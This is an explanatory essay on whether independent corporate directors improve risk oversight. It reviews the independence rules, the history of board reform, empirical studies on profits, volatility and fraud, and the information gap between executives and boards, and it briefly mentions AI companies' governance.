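# Independent Directors and Corporate Risk Oversight: The Evidence and What It Means for AI Companies

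## What independent directors are and what they are expected to do about risk

An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no family or business tie to it that the relevant rule counts as compromising. Independent directors now hold 86% of board seats at S&P 500 companies, an average of 9.2 out of 10.7, according to an annual survey by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025). On 65% of these boards, the chief executive is the only director who is not independent. Regulators, stock exchanges and investors have pushed for more independent directors for half a century because they believe that people whose livelihoods do not depend on the chief executive will ask harder questions, including about what could go badly wrong.

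### What a board can do, and in how much time

Shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The board approves the largest decisions, such as a merger or a move into a new line of business, and can demand documents and explanations from anyone in the company. Executives, rather than the board, run the company. Directors act by majority vote, so one worried director can speak up but can stop very little without support from colleagues.

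An inside director is a board member who is also an executive or employee of the company. An outside director is any other board member, including the company's own banker or lawyer. Some older studies and rules use this broader category, which includes many directors who are not independent.

Independent directors work part-time. In the latest year, S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average, and their audit committees met 8.1 times. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, a review for the National Association of Corporate Directors (Sikora, 2025), puts an independent director's commitment at more than 300 hours a year, up from less than 250 a decade earlier. A separate survey by Spencer Stuart found 242 hours for directors of public companies. Even the higher figure comes to less than six hours a week. Nine directors at that rate work about 2,700 hours a year in total, roughly the same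 as one executive working 52 hours a week without holidays, and they may oversee a company with a hundred thousand employees. Longer hours are only a partial remedy, since Sikora warns that past some point they raise doubts about independence, presumably because a director who is at the company every day becomes too much like a manager.

### The agency problem and the two jobs of a board

The usual argument for independent directors starts from what economists call the agency problem. The executives who run a large company own little of it, and its thousands of shareholders cannot watch them closely. Executives can therefore overpay themselves, buy other companies for the prestige of running a larger one, or hide bad results. *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007) gives the conventional view that boards exist to reduce these problems, with shareholders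 electing directors to check managers on their behalf.

Boards both monitor executives, by checking what they do, and advise them, by helping them decide. The two jobs are hard to combine. A chief executive will share doubts and half-formed plans with an adviser, but has reason to share fewer of them with someone who may later treat them as grounds for dismissal. Inside directors know the business best, which makes them useful in discussing strategy, but they report to the chief executive, whom the board has to monitor. Chief executives also don't seem very satisfied with the advice they get. In a 2025 study by Spencer Stuart, only 22% reported effective support from their boards.

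Risk oversight is mostly monitoring. The board's job is to learn what could go seriously wrong, judge whether management is handling it, and intervene if it isn't. A board can fail by not knowing about a danger or by not acting on it. For example, the directors of a chemicals company may never hear that a pressure valve keeps sticking, or they may hear of it and accept an assurance that the repair can wait until the next shutdown. Better information fixes only the first kind of failure.

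The formal rules require fairly little of boards on risk. The New York Stock Exchange leaves the assessment and management of risk to the chief executive and senior managers. The board's audit committee must discuss the policies that govern how they do this, and should discuss the company's major *financial* exposures and the steps management has taken to control them. It must also help the board oversee compliance with the law. A committee could meet all these requirements without ever asking about the safety of a particular piece of equipment, such as a valve. Delaware corporate law adds the Caremark duty, which requires directors to try in good faith to set up and monitor a reporting system for serious legal and safety problems. Few boards have a separate risk committee. Spencer Stuart finds one at 11% of S&P 500 companies, and at 57% of those in finance, where regulators require many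 companies to have one. 15% of S&P 500 companies have a committee for environment, health and safety.

### Four things that go by the name of independence

People who call a director independent may mean that she has no job at the company, no business ties to it, no friendships with its executives, or no financial stake in it. A director with no financial stake, meaning no shares or other claim whose value depends on the company's profits, is *financially disinterested*. A director can easily meet some of these conditions and not others.

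Ruth Hale, an invented director, is a retired engineer on the board of that chemicals company. She has never worked there, and neither she nor any relative does business with it. She has been close friends with the chief executive since university and owns $3 million of the company's shares. Despite the friendship and the shares, the NYSE's rules allow her board to declare her independent. If Hale sold all her shares and took her fees in cash, she would no longer gain from higher profits, which would arguably make her a better judge of whether to shut one of the company's plants. But if the company had also paid her $150,000 two years ago for advice on that plant, the same rules would bar her board from calling her independent.

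The NYSE's definition has two layers, and Nasdaq's is similar in substance. The board must first determine that the director has no "material relationship" with the company, either directly or through another organisation. Certain facts then rule a person out whatever the board thinks:

- employment by the company within the last three years, or a close relative's service as one of its executive officers in that time;
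- more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company, to the director or a close relative, in any twelve months of the last three years, leaving aside directors' fees and pensions for past work;
- a current job or partnership at the company's audit firm, or personal work on its audit within three years, with similar limits for relatives;
- a post within three years, held by the director or a close relative, as an executive officer of another company while one of this company's present executives sat on the committee that set pay there;
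- a current job at a business that, in any of the last three years, paid the company or received from it more than $1 million or 2% of that business's own revenue, whichever is greater. A relative's job counts if the relative is an executive officer.

An employee of a supplier with $50 billion in revenue could pass the last threshold even if the supplier sold the company nearly $1 billion of goods a year. The board would still have to find that the relationship was not material.

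Friendship is not on the list. A board could count it as a material relationship, but the courts have given boards little reason to. Gordon cites *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that an allegation of personal friendship alone does not raise a reasonable doubt about a director's independence. Critics had long argued that directors and executives come from the same social world and go easy on one another, but most courts rejected that argument too. Delaware's lower court has sometimes examined such ties more closely. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, it found that professors on a special committee had not met the standard for independence.

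The NYSE does not treat even a significant shareholding as a bar to independence by itself, because its concern is independence from management. Reformers have generally gone further and wanted directors to own shares. Gordon lists stock-based pay among the devices that made directors *more* independent, since it gives them a reason to side with shareholders against executives. Companies have adopted the practice. The average S&P 500 director earns $336,352 a year, and stock awards make up 59% of directors' pay. The typical independent director of a large American company is therefore a shareholder by design, and few such directors are financially disinterested.

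### From insiders to independents

Gordon describes the typical board around 1950 as made up of the company's senior officers, a few outsiders with deep ties to the company, such as its banker or lawyer, and a few nominally independent directors handpicked by the chief executive. Independent directors' share of large companies' board seats rose from about 20% then to about 75% by 2005. The share held by insiders fell from 49% in 1950 to 16% in 2000, with most of the decline after 1970.

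Gordon combined these figures from several studies with different samples and definitions, because no single study covers the whole period. The insider series comes from 81 mostly large companies that survived from 1935 to 2000. He had no direct count of outsiders with business ties before 1970, so he applied the 1970 proportions to earlier years. He thinks this probably overstates the number of independent directors in those years, which would mean the actual increase was larger than the figures show.

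The standard for independence rose along with the number of independent directors. In 1962 the NYSE still counted anyone outside management as an outside director. The term "independent director" came into use only in the 1970s, after well-publicised business failures, including the collapse of the Penn Central railroad, and revelations that companies had paid bribes and made illegal campaign contributions. The first steps were cautious. The NYSE's 1977 rule for audit committees admitted directors whose firms had "customary" commercial or banking relationships with the company, unless the board found that these would interfere with their judgment. A year later the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that companies label each outside director as affiliated or independent, but withdrew the proposal when companies objected. The SEC's own survey found that nearly 30% of outside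 directors were affiliated.

Gordon attributes the long shift toward independent boards to two developments. First, the purpose of companies narrowed. Managers in the 1950s saw themselves as balancing the claims of workers, customers and shareholders, which insiders could do as well as anyone. By the 1990s the aim was shareholders' wealth, and insiders looked conflicted. Second, regulators and accounting bodies forced companies to disclose much more, so share prices carried more information. A director with no inside knowledge could now judge a chief executive by the share price and analysts' reports. Managers had resisted independent boards, but came to accept them as a buffer against hostile takeovers and as a substitute for heavier regulation after scandals.

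If Gordon is right, independent directors could replace insiders partly because the market price made up for what they did not know. But a price reflects only what investors have found out, so it would not reflect a sticking valve that they have not heard about. Directors who rely on outside signals will therefore be weakest at overseeing risks that the company has kept to itself or has not noticed.

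The last push came after Enron and WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. In February 2002 the SEC's chairman asked the stock exchanges to review their governance standards, and that summer Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required public companies to have an audit committee made up solely of independent directors. The SEC turned this into a condition of listing in April 2003. Its order of 4 November 2003, in the Federal Register (2003), then approved wider rules from the NYSE and Nasdaq. Under the NYSE's version:

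- independent directors must form a majority of the board;
- only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit, executive pay and the nomination of directors;
- directors from outside management must meet regularly without executives in the room;
- each company must publish guidelines that cover, among other things, directors' access to managers and to independent advisers.

A company in which one person or group holds more than half the votes does not need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees, but it still needs an independent audit committee. When the SEC (2003) announced its approval of these rules, its chairman, William Donaldson, promised "significant benefits" for investors.

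### Less risk of what kind, to whom, and compared with which board?

The question of whether independent directors reduce risk is too vague to answer without specifying the kind of risk. Most research on boards measures risk by return volatility, which is how much a company's share return varies. This can miss tail risk, the chance and size of rare, very large losses. A company that insures against earthquakes can have steady returns for twenty years and then fail after a single earthquake, even though its low volatility until then made it look safe.

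The people who bear a company's losses differ in how much risk they want it to take. Shareholders who own a small slice of several hundred companies lose little when one fails. They may want each company to take more risk than its chief executive would, because the chief executive's career and fortune depend on that one company. A board that monitored perfectly on shareholders' behalf might well increase risk. Lenders would rather it did not, because they share the losses and few of the gains. People who live beside a chemical plant have no vote for the board and no claim on the profits, but they may suffer external harm, which is damage borne by people other than the company's owners and lenders. The agency problem, as economists usually state it, gives directors no reason to protect them.

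Findings about board independence also depend on which boards are compared. Over fifty years, American companies replaced boards of insiders with boards of outsiders, a much larger change than adding one more independent director to a board that already has nine. That smaller change is almost the only kind large American companies can still make. Kim and Huang note in *Proxy Season 2026* that further gains in independence may be limited because so many chief executives sit on their own boards. Comparing boards that are between 80% and 90% independent provides little evidence about the effects of the earlier rise from 20% to 75%. It provides even less about directors with no financial stake, the kind of overseer Anthropic wants in the trustees who elect most of its board, because nearly all the directors in those studies own shares.

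## What happens on average when boards become more independent

In large samples, American companies with more independent boards earn about the same profits as other companies. They are caught in fraud less often, but researchers disagree about whether these companies take more or less risk. These comparisons are hard to interpret because companies choose their own boards and often change them when things are going badly.

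### Why a simple comparison misleads

Independent directors can appear to increase risk even when they reduce it, if troubled companies are more likely to add them. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies are in trouble, each with a 30% chance of a serious loss next year, and the other 80 are healthy, each with a 5% chance. Worried investors persuade 15 of the troubled companies to add independent directors, and 10 of the healthy ones also do so. If the new directors have no effect, about five of the 25 companies that added them will suffer a serious loss (20%), as will about five of the other 75 (7%). Independent directors will then appear to triple the risk. If they instead cut the risk at each company they join by a fifth, the rate at those companies will fall to 16%, which is still more than twice the rate at the others.

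Economists call this problem endogeneity. A company's past results and risks shape its board, so a correlation between board independence and results or risk does not show what the board caused. Bhagat and Black (1998) found in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* that large American companies with low profits go on to make their boards more independent. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) explain this as bargaining in their survey of the research, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*. A chief executive with excellent results is hard to replace and can negotiate for a friendlier board, while one with poor results has to accept more independent directors.

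The bias can also make independent directors look more effective than they are. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) found that companies whose independent directors left unexpectedly were more likely afterwards to restate their accounts, face shareholder lawsuits and suffer an extreme fall in their share price. Losing a good monitor could explain some of that, but directors may also have resigned because they saw trouble coming.

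### Profits and share prices

Bhagat and Black found no evidence that companies with more independent boards performed better than others over the long run. Hermalin and Weisbach found the same in the wider literature, for accounting profits and for Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. They were not surprised, because so many things affect profits that the effect of a few board meetings would be hard to detect.

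Boards with more outsiders seem to make different decisions. Hermalin and Weisbach cite a 1992 study of takeovers by Byrd and Hickman, in which the buyer's shares fell 1.86% on the announcement when independent directors held fewer than half the board seats, but only 0.07% when they held at least half. That suggests investors expected fewer bad acquisitions from the more independent boards, although these companies also chose their own boards, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

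The estimated effect on profits depends heavily on the method. *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance* (Wintoki, Linck and Netter, 2012) uses data on more than 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003 to estimate the link between the share of outside directors and return on assets, which is operating income before depreciation divided by total assets. The table converts four of the paper's estimates into the effect of a ten-point rise in outsiders' share of the board, say from 60% to 70%. The 95% margins of error are calculated from the paper's reported statistics.

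| What the estimate allows for | Change in return on assets (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Size, age, debt and similar traits | −0.27 | ±0.15 |
| These traits and lasting differences between companies | +0.20 | ±0.16 |
| These traits and past profits | +0.06 | ±0.15 |
| All of the above, using older data to predict the current board | −0.11 | ±1.5 |

The negative estimate probably reflects the bargaining that Hermalin and Weisbach describe, in which able chief executives earn high profits and get less independent boards. Comparing each company with itself over time removes lasting differences in ability, but it creates a new error. Suppose two companies both earn 10% on average, but by luck one earns 12% and then 8%, while the other earns 8% and then 12%. After the bad first year, the second company's shareholders demand more outside directors, and the recovery then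 looks like the directors' work. The estimate can therefore change from negative to positive even if the directors have no effect.

Once Wintoki and colleagues accounted for past profits, neither link was distinguishable from zero. They concluded that board structure has no causal relation to current performance, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. Their preferred estimate has such a wide margin of error that a ten-point rise in the share of outsiders could raise or lower return on assets by more than a percentage point. Their method also fails if an unmeasured factor changes over time and affects both boards and profits. In their simulations, standard statistical tests often missed that kind of bias. They consider natural experiments better evidence where they exist.

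A director's sudden death is one such experiment, because it removes a director for reasons unrelated to the company. *The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) examines share prices after sudden deaths in the United States between 1994 and 2007. In an early draft, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008) describe searching news reports and company filings for every director's death they could find, then keeping those from causes such as heart attacks, strokes and plane crashes. They excluded deaths from cancer or after surgery, which investors might have expected. The published sample has 229 deaths, including 108 of independent directors.

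Share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died, or about $35 million for a company of average size in the sample, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). The fall was larger if the director had chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the swing vote, and smaller if the director had served for a long time. The share return was 1.8 percentage points higher if the current chief executive had appointed the director. The draft reports no significant reaction to the deaths of insiders or of "grey" directors (outsiders with ties to the company).

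This is good evidence that investors value independent directors, though investors may be wrong about what directors do. It does not show that companies should have more of them. The company will usually replace the director who died with another independent one, after a search that takes about six months on average, so the price change partly reflects the loss of a particular person and the disruption that follows. Share prices also fell more when the board had fewer independent directors, which suggests that the tenth independent director on a board is worth less than the third.

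Researchers have also used geography to address endogeneity. Executives are more willing to join a board near home, so a company with many other headquarters nearby can recruit independent directors more easily. In *The Supply of Corporate Directors and Board Independence*, Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis (2011) counted how many companies from other industries were within sixty miles of each company's headquarters. Their sample consisted of S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2006, excluding financial companies and utilities. A larger local supply of potential directors made boards more independent, except at the largest quarter of companies, which can attract directors from anywhere.

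They then used local supply, city size and industry norms to predict how independent each board would be, and compared those predictions with company results. Greater predicted independence was associated with higher market value and better operating performance, whereas an ordinary regression on the same companies showed no significant effect. The result is causal only if nearby headquarters affect a company's results solely through its board, but they might also bring customers, lenders or skilled staff. Knyazeva and colleagues ran many checks, including for local education and unemployment, but concede that conclusive proof is "virtually impossible to obtain". A larger local supply also gave companies more independent directors with executive experience, so some of the benefit may have come from experience rather than independence.

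In a later survey, Masulis (2020), who co-wrote the local-supply study, interprets the recent evidence as showing that independence affects performance. The survey also discusses major limitations of the usual measure of independence. The causal evidence is stronger than when Hermalin and Weisbach wrote, but it relies on a few unusual sources of variation, and the local-supply result does not cover the largest companies.

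### What the 2002–2003 rules did to volatility

The stock exchange rules that followed Enron forced some companies to change their boards, while others already complied. Researchers can compare how the two groups changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. The figures below are invented.

| Average annual return volatility | Before the rules | After the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
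| Companies that had to add independent directors | 50% | 38% | −12 points |
| Companies that already complied | 40% | 34% | −6 points |

Volatility fell by 12 points, from 50% to 38%, at the companies forced to change their boards. It also fell by 6 points, from 40% to 34%, at companies that did not have to change, perhaps because markets had calmed down. The forced companies' new directors therefore can't be credited with the whole 12-point fall, and the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes: (38 − 50) − (34 − 40) = −6 points. Comparing the two groups only after the rules would make the forced companies look riskier, because they were already more volatile before the rules.

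That answer is causal only if volatility at the forced companies would also have fallen by 6 points without the rules. It might instead have fallen by the same proportion as in the comparison group, where the drop from 40% to 34% was a 15% decline. That would have taken the forced companies from 50% to 42.5%, and the effect of the new directors would then be 4.5 points. The causal reading also requires that nothing else affected one group more than the other at the same time, and that the rules did not affect the comparison group's boards.

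Many companies in the comparison group, which already complied with the rules, also changed their boards. *Board changes and CEO turnover* (Dah, Frye and Hurst, 2014) found that about 56% of them added independent directors, while about 26% reduced the number they had, moving closer to the required 50%. Some noncompliant companies met the rules without changing their directors, because the new definition of independence let them reclassify existing ones. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a test that treats these companies as a placebo group. Litvak points out in *Defensive Management* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applied to every American public company, so a test within the United States cannot rule out other causes of a change in risk.

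Jiraporn and Lee (2018), in *How do Independent Directors Influence Corporate Risk-Taking?*, estimated that board independence cut the total volatility of companies' daily share returns by 24.87%, and the company-specific part of that volatility by 12.60%. They conclude that managers had been taking too much risk and that stricter monitoring stopped them.

The gap between those two figures is odd. Total volatility combines movements specific to a company with movements it shares with the market. If the total fell by about 25% and the specific part by only 13%, the shared part must have fallen by more than 25%. A board can cause this, for instance by reducing debt. But it would also happen if the forced companies were more sensitive to the market, which was calming down anyway.

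Bradley and Chen (2014), in *Does Board Independence Reduce the Cost of Debt?*, used the same rules and reached the opposite conclusion, that independent directors set policies that increase risk. They found that independence lowered borrowing costs at companies with little debt and raised them at companies with a lot. They argue that independent directors act for shareholders, whose interests conflict most with lenders' when a company has a lot of debt. *How do independent directors view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?*, by Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues, fits this account. It used the same rules and found that companies that had to add independent directors cut back their social-responsibility activities relative to companies that did not.

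So it is unclear even whether making boards more independent raises or lowers risk on average. Jiraporn and Lee's estimate is large and looks precise, but the comparison behind it is too weak for it to outweigh Bradley and Chen's.

### Fraud and other misconduct

Fraud is arguably a better test of oversight than volatility, because shareholders need accounts they can trust and checking them is the board's job. *An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition* (Beasley, 1996) matched 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar ones that had not. The companies that had not committed fraud had significantly higher proportions of outside directors. This held for grey directors as well as independent ones, which suggests that having outsiders on the board may matter more than whether they have ties to the company. Whether a company had an audit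 committee made no significant difference.

In a larger test of American cases from 1978 to 2001, *Board Composition and Corporate Fraud* (Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma, 2004) compared 133 companies accused of fraud with 133 matched companies (reported in Accounting Today, 2004). The accused companies had fewer independent directors on their boards and less independent audit, pay and nominating committees.

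Matching companies by size and industry does not remove endogeneity. A domineering chief executive might both fill the board with friends and falsify the accounts, in which case the weak board would not have caused the fraud. Researchers can also count only detected frauds. If independent directors uncover more of the fraud that occurs, companies with independent boards will look less honest than they are, and these studies will understate the benefit of independence.

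In *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct*, Neville, Byron and colleagues (2019) combined 135 studies covering more than 20 countries, by the count of Lehigh College of Business, where two of the authors worked. They found that companies with more independent boards generally had less misconduct. The link varied depending on whether independence meant the whole board, the audit committee or a chair separate from the chief executive, and it was stronger in countries with less corruption. Pooling so many studies makes the correlation unlikely to be a fluke, but it doesn't rule out domineering chief executives as the explanation, since they could affect the results of every study.

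### What an average can hide

A rule can affect every company and still have an average effect of zero, for example if it raises profits by 2% at half of them and lowers profits by 2% at the other half. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) found this kind of split in the effects of board independence, depending on how easily outsiders can learn about the company. *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions*, a meta-analysis of 86 articles covering 40 nations, finds that the effects also depend on local institutions, informal ones more than formal ones.

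Hermalin and Weisbach point out that no single mix of directors is likely to suit every company. If each company had already found the mix that suited it, researchers would see no link between independence and profits. Requiring more independence would then push many companies away from their best mix, though a regulator might take the lack of a link as a sign that the requirement would be harmless.

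Averages are even harder to interpret for risk, because good oversight does not always mean less risk. In *How Do Independent Directors Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jiraporn and Lee note that managers may be too cautious, but that performance pay can also make them too bold. Suppose volatility of 30% would be best for shareholders at two companies, but one is at 40% and the other at 20%. Ideal boards would bring both to 30%, leaving the average unchanged. If boards instead cut both by ten points, a study would find a large fall in risk, even though the cautious company was now further from the best level for its shareholders.

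Volatility can also rise because directors are doing their job. Suppose the directors of the chemicals company learn about the sticking valve, shut the plant for repairs and tell investors, and the shares fall 8% in a day. If the shares' annual volatility was 30%, that fall raises it to about 31%. If the directors had never heard about the valve, volatility would have stayed at 30%, at least until the valve failed.

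## What independent directors know and how they find out

Independent directors get most of their information about a company from the executives they oversee. Executives know more than these directors can find out, and this gap, called the directors' information disadvantage, may explain why independent boards seem to help some companies and hurt others. Judging by how well they trade their companies' shares, directors know a fair amount about profits. It is much less clear whether they hear about a dangerous plant or a reckless trading position.

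### How a warning gets lost on its way to the board

An engineer at the chemicals company reports that a relief valve stuck in three of its last ten tests, that a vessel could burst if the valve stuck during a pressure surge, and that replacing it would close the unit for two weeks. The plant manager, who has a production target to meet, tells the head of operations that the valve has a reliability problem and that the plant will replace it at the October shutdown. The head of operations, who oversees fourteen plants with hundreds of open repairs, tells the chief executive that the plants completed 97% of safety-critical maintenance on time. The chief executive puts that figure in the board papers next to a green dot.

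Each person in this chain shortened the report for a busier reader, without lying. The alarming part was the easiest to drop because it was detailed, uncertain and awkward. If the engineer, the plant manager, the head of operations and the chief executive each pass on 70% of the serious warnings they have, the board will hear only 24% of the engineer's serious warnings (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

Banks have a similar problem with their traders. A bank's risk department may condense thousands of positions into one estimate of what the bank could lose on an ordinary bad day. A position that earns a little every week but would lose billions in a crash may barely change that estimate, so directors who read it every month may never learn that the position exists.

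Directors can ask questions, but they have to know which ones to ask. A director who asks which relief valves failed their latest test and are still in use will find the problem, while one who asks whether the plants are safe will hear about the 97%. Ruth Hale, the retired engineer on the board, might think to ask about the valves, but she probably wouldn't think of the equivalent question about the company's currency trades.

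Companies rarely let researchers see what happens in the boardroom, but in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) studied the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Management presented only one option on 99% of the issues discussed. The boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time and asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues. Still, in 63% of meetings they asked for more information, took some initiative of their own, or did not vote as the chief executive wanted.

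Disagreement may be rare partly because chief executives avoid bringing proposals they expect to lose. Giving directors only one option is more worrying, because it lets management decide which alternatives they hear about. However, eleven partly state-owned companies in one country are a small basis for generalising.

### Why a chief executive might tell a tough board less

Some of the filtering may be deliberate. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, a paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2007, modelled a chief executive's decision about whether to share information with the board. They assume that chief executives like advice but dislike being overruled, both because they enjoy control and because losing it would weaken their authority. They also assume that a board with more information is better at advising and at monitoring, and that it depends on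 the chief executive for facts about the company. The model has four steps:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is. Challenging the chief executive costs a more independent board less, so it monitors harder.
2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. With probability *c*, only the chief executive learns the relevant facts about the company, and can choose whether to tell the board. Otherwise the board learns them too.
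3. The board gathers some information of its own and decides how hard to monitor.
4. With probability *π*, which is higher the harder the board monitors, the board takes control and picks the project. Otherwise the chief executive picks it, after hearing the board's advice.

Sharing information therefore improves the board's advice but also makes the board more likely to take over. The chief executive's choice can depend on the board, as in this invented example. Keeping control is worth 10 to the chief executive, advice from a well-informed board adds 3, and losing control leaves the chief executive with nothing.

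| | Friendly board | Tough board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control after staying silent | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of losing control after sharing | 20% | 60% |
| Expected payoff from silence | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Expected payoff from sharing | 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 | 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 |
| Chief executive's choice | Share | Stay silent |

Suppose the decision is worth $100 million to shareholders if an informed board makes it, and $85 million if the chief executive makes it with good advice. If the chief executive doesn't share information, those values fall to $75 million and $70 million. Shareholders can then expect $88 million with the friendly board (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 85) but only $71.5 million with the tough one (0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 70). They would get $94 million from a tough board that knew everything, but the chief executive won't tell it everything.

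Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management. Independence hurts shareholders only when it makes the board so tough that the chief executive stops sharing information with it. Adams and Ferreira doubt that a board could prevent this by punishing chief executives who hide things. Part-time directors may not know what information they need, and they could not easily tell a chief executive who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report.

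The argument for friendly boards is weaker for risk oversight. Chief executives planning a merger may well want the board's advice, but those dealing with a sticking valve already know what to do and mainly want to avoid closing the unit for two weeks. If advice is worth nothing in the example above, the chief executive gets 8 from sharing with the friendly board and 9 from staying silent, and so tells even the friendly board nothing. Fear of blame could still lead chief executives to tell the board about a danger, because the board would then share responsibility if something went wrong.

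Another possible remedy in the model is to lower *c* by making it easier for directors to learn the facts without the chief executive's help. Silence then protects the chief executive less, so shareholders can choose a tougher board.

### Where outside directors helped and where they hurt

If information is the main obstacle, outside directors should help most at companies that are easy to understand from outside. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested this using rules that forced some companies to change their boards. Their main estimates rely on a requirement that audit committees be fully independent, which appeared in stock exchange rules in 1999, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In a 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues reported that 36% of the companies in their sample did not meet this requirement in 2000. By 2005, the share of outside directors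 had risen by about 11 percentage points more at these companies than at the others.

They measured the cost of learning about a company by how well stock analysts could follow it. Information was costly, on this measure, if few analysts forecast the company's profits, if their forecasts differed widely, or if the average forecast turned out to be far from the actual figure. Duchin and colleagues ranked companies on each of these and averaged the ranks into an index. They then estimated an equation of this form:

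Change in performance = *β* × (change in outsiders' share) + *γ* × (change in outsiders' share × information cost) + other factors

The effect of adding outsiders is *β* + *γ* × information cost. If *γ* is negative, outsiders do less good as information gets harder to obtain, and past some point they do harm. To deal with endogeneity, Duchin and colleagues used only the part of each board's change predicted by whether the company had met the rules in 2000.

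Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, a law review article, sets out the published estimates for a ten-point rise in the share of independent directors:

| | Quarter of companies with the lowest information cost | Quarter with the highest information cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3 percentage points | −1.7 percentage points |
| Tobin's Q | +8.1% | −15.8% |
| Annual share return | +3.8 percentage points | −2.4 percentage points |

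Across all companies the gains and losses cancelled out, which could explain why so many earlier studies found no effect. But the estimates are surprisingly large. On a board of ten, a ten-point rise in the share of independent directors means giving one more seat to an independent director, and it is hard to believe that this typically reduces an opaque company's value relative to its assets by about a sixth.

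Companies seem to adjust their boards to the cost of information, but only slightly. In one estimate Tung cites, the share of independent directors was just 2.7% lower in the quarter of companies with the highest information cost than in the quarter with the lowest. Tung thinks some managers at easily understood companies had been keeping independent directors out to avoid oversight, while some opaque companies had good reasons to have more insiders.

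Tung also doubts that analysts' forecasts are a good measure of what directors can learn. Directors can see budgets and internal reports that analysts never get, so a board may understand its company fairly well even when analysts do not. Companies can also influence the measure, since analysts forecast profits more accurately when managers give them better guidance.

Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, make a more damaging criticism. When they compared companies the rules had affected with similar companies in the comparison group, failing to meet the rules no longer reliably predicted how much a board would change, so it could not be used to estimate the effect of that change. The two groups had also followed different trends before the rules took effect. Atanasov and Black found the same problems in other papers that used these rules. Duchin and colleagues posted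 comments on an earlier version in 2015, but Atanasov and Black still call the method unusable in the 2021 article.

The idea that outside directors do better at transparent companies remains plausible. It follows from several theories, and Duchin and colleagues found the same pattern in their draft with each of the three measures of information cost. But the figures in the table are not reliable enough to use in deciding how many insiders a particular company should keep.

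### What directors' share trades show

Some critics of independent boards argue that executives can withhold information from directors. Ravina and Sapienza (2009), in *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, tested this by comparing how much independent directors and executives made trading their own companies' shares, since people who know more about a company should make more from such trades. Their data covered about 528,000 trades, 196,211 of them by independent directors, at 10,654 American companies from 1986 to 2003.

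Shares that independent directors bought went on to beat the market by a substantial margin. Executives' purchases did better, but the difference was fairly small at most time horizons. Directors on the audit committee earned 1.89% more than other independent directors at the longest horizon, which suggests that they gained information from committee work.

Ravina and Sapienza found that the gap between executives' and independent directors' trading returns was largest at companies that scored worst on an index of governance quality, where shareholders most needed well-informed directors. Executives' purchases at these companies beat the market by 21%, and independent directors earned noticeably less. At the best-governed companies the gap disappeared.

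Sales are harder to interpret, because people also sell shares to buy a house or diversify their savings. On average, neither group beat the market when selling, but both did when they sold before a sharp fall in the share price or around a restatement of the company's accounts. Some independent directors therefore seem to have known about trouble before investors did. This is not very reassuring about oversight, because the sales protected the directors' own money but don't show whether they did anything to protect the company.

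These results cover only directors who trade. In an average company and year, about half of the independent directors traded, and those who knew little may have been more likely to stay out of the market. The comparison also misses anything executives don't know. If the chief executive has never heard about the sticking valve, executives and independent directors will both trade as if it didn't exist, and the directors will look well informed.

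### Whether boards can make companies more open

How hard it is for directors to get information about a company can change, because directors can press for better reporting and managers may offer it to attract good directors. Duchin and colleagues treat this difficulty as fixed for each company. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, tested whether companies became more open after the 2003 rules made them add independent directors. About 30% of the companies in their sample lacked an independent majority in 2000.

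Dealers buy shares at one price and sell them at a higher one, and they widen the gap when they think some traders know more than they do. Armstrong and colleagues' main measure is an estimate of the part of the gap that comes from this concern. At companies whose boards became more independent, the typical increase of 18 percentage points in the proportion of independent directors reduced this part of the gap by about 6%. Managers also published profit forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies.

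Public documents can be useful even to directors who can read internal ones. Armstrong and colleagues argue that managers are open with directors mainly about things that don't hurt the managers themselves. Public statements are harder to slant because auditors and regulators check them and misleading ones can lead to lawsuits. If a chief executive publishes a profit forecast, directors also have more reason to trust the internal budget behind it.

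Some managers seem to have resisted. Armstrong and colleagues looked at companies where insiders owned a lot of shares or where the current chief executive had been in office when many of the independent directors joined. At these companies, managers' forecasts became less precise after the board changed, and to some extent less frequent. Adams and Ferreira's model would predict this, since these managers faced closer oversight and were in a position to say less. The other measures of openness did not show the same pattern.

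A 6% improvement is modest, and the directors may not have caused all of it. The study relies on the same set of rules that Atanasov and Black examined, so their criticism probably applies here too. Some of the improvement also came before companies had changed their boards. Armstrong and colleagues think managers may have been preparing for the new directors, but these companies may also have already been becoming more open for other reasons.

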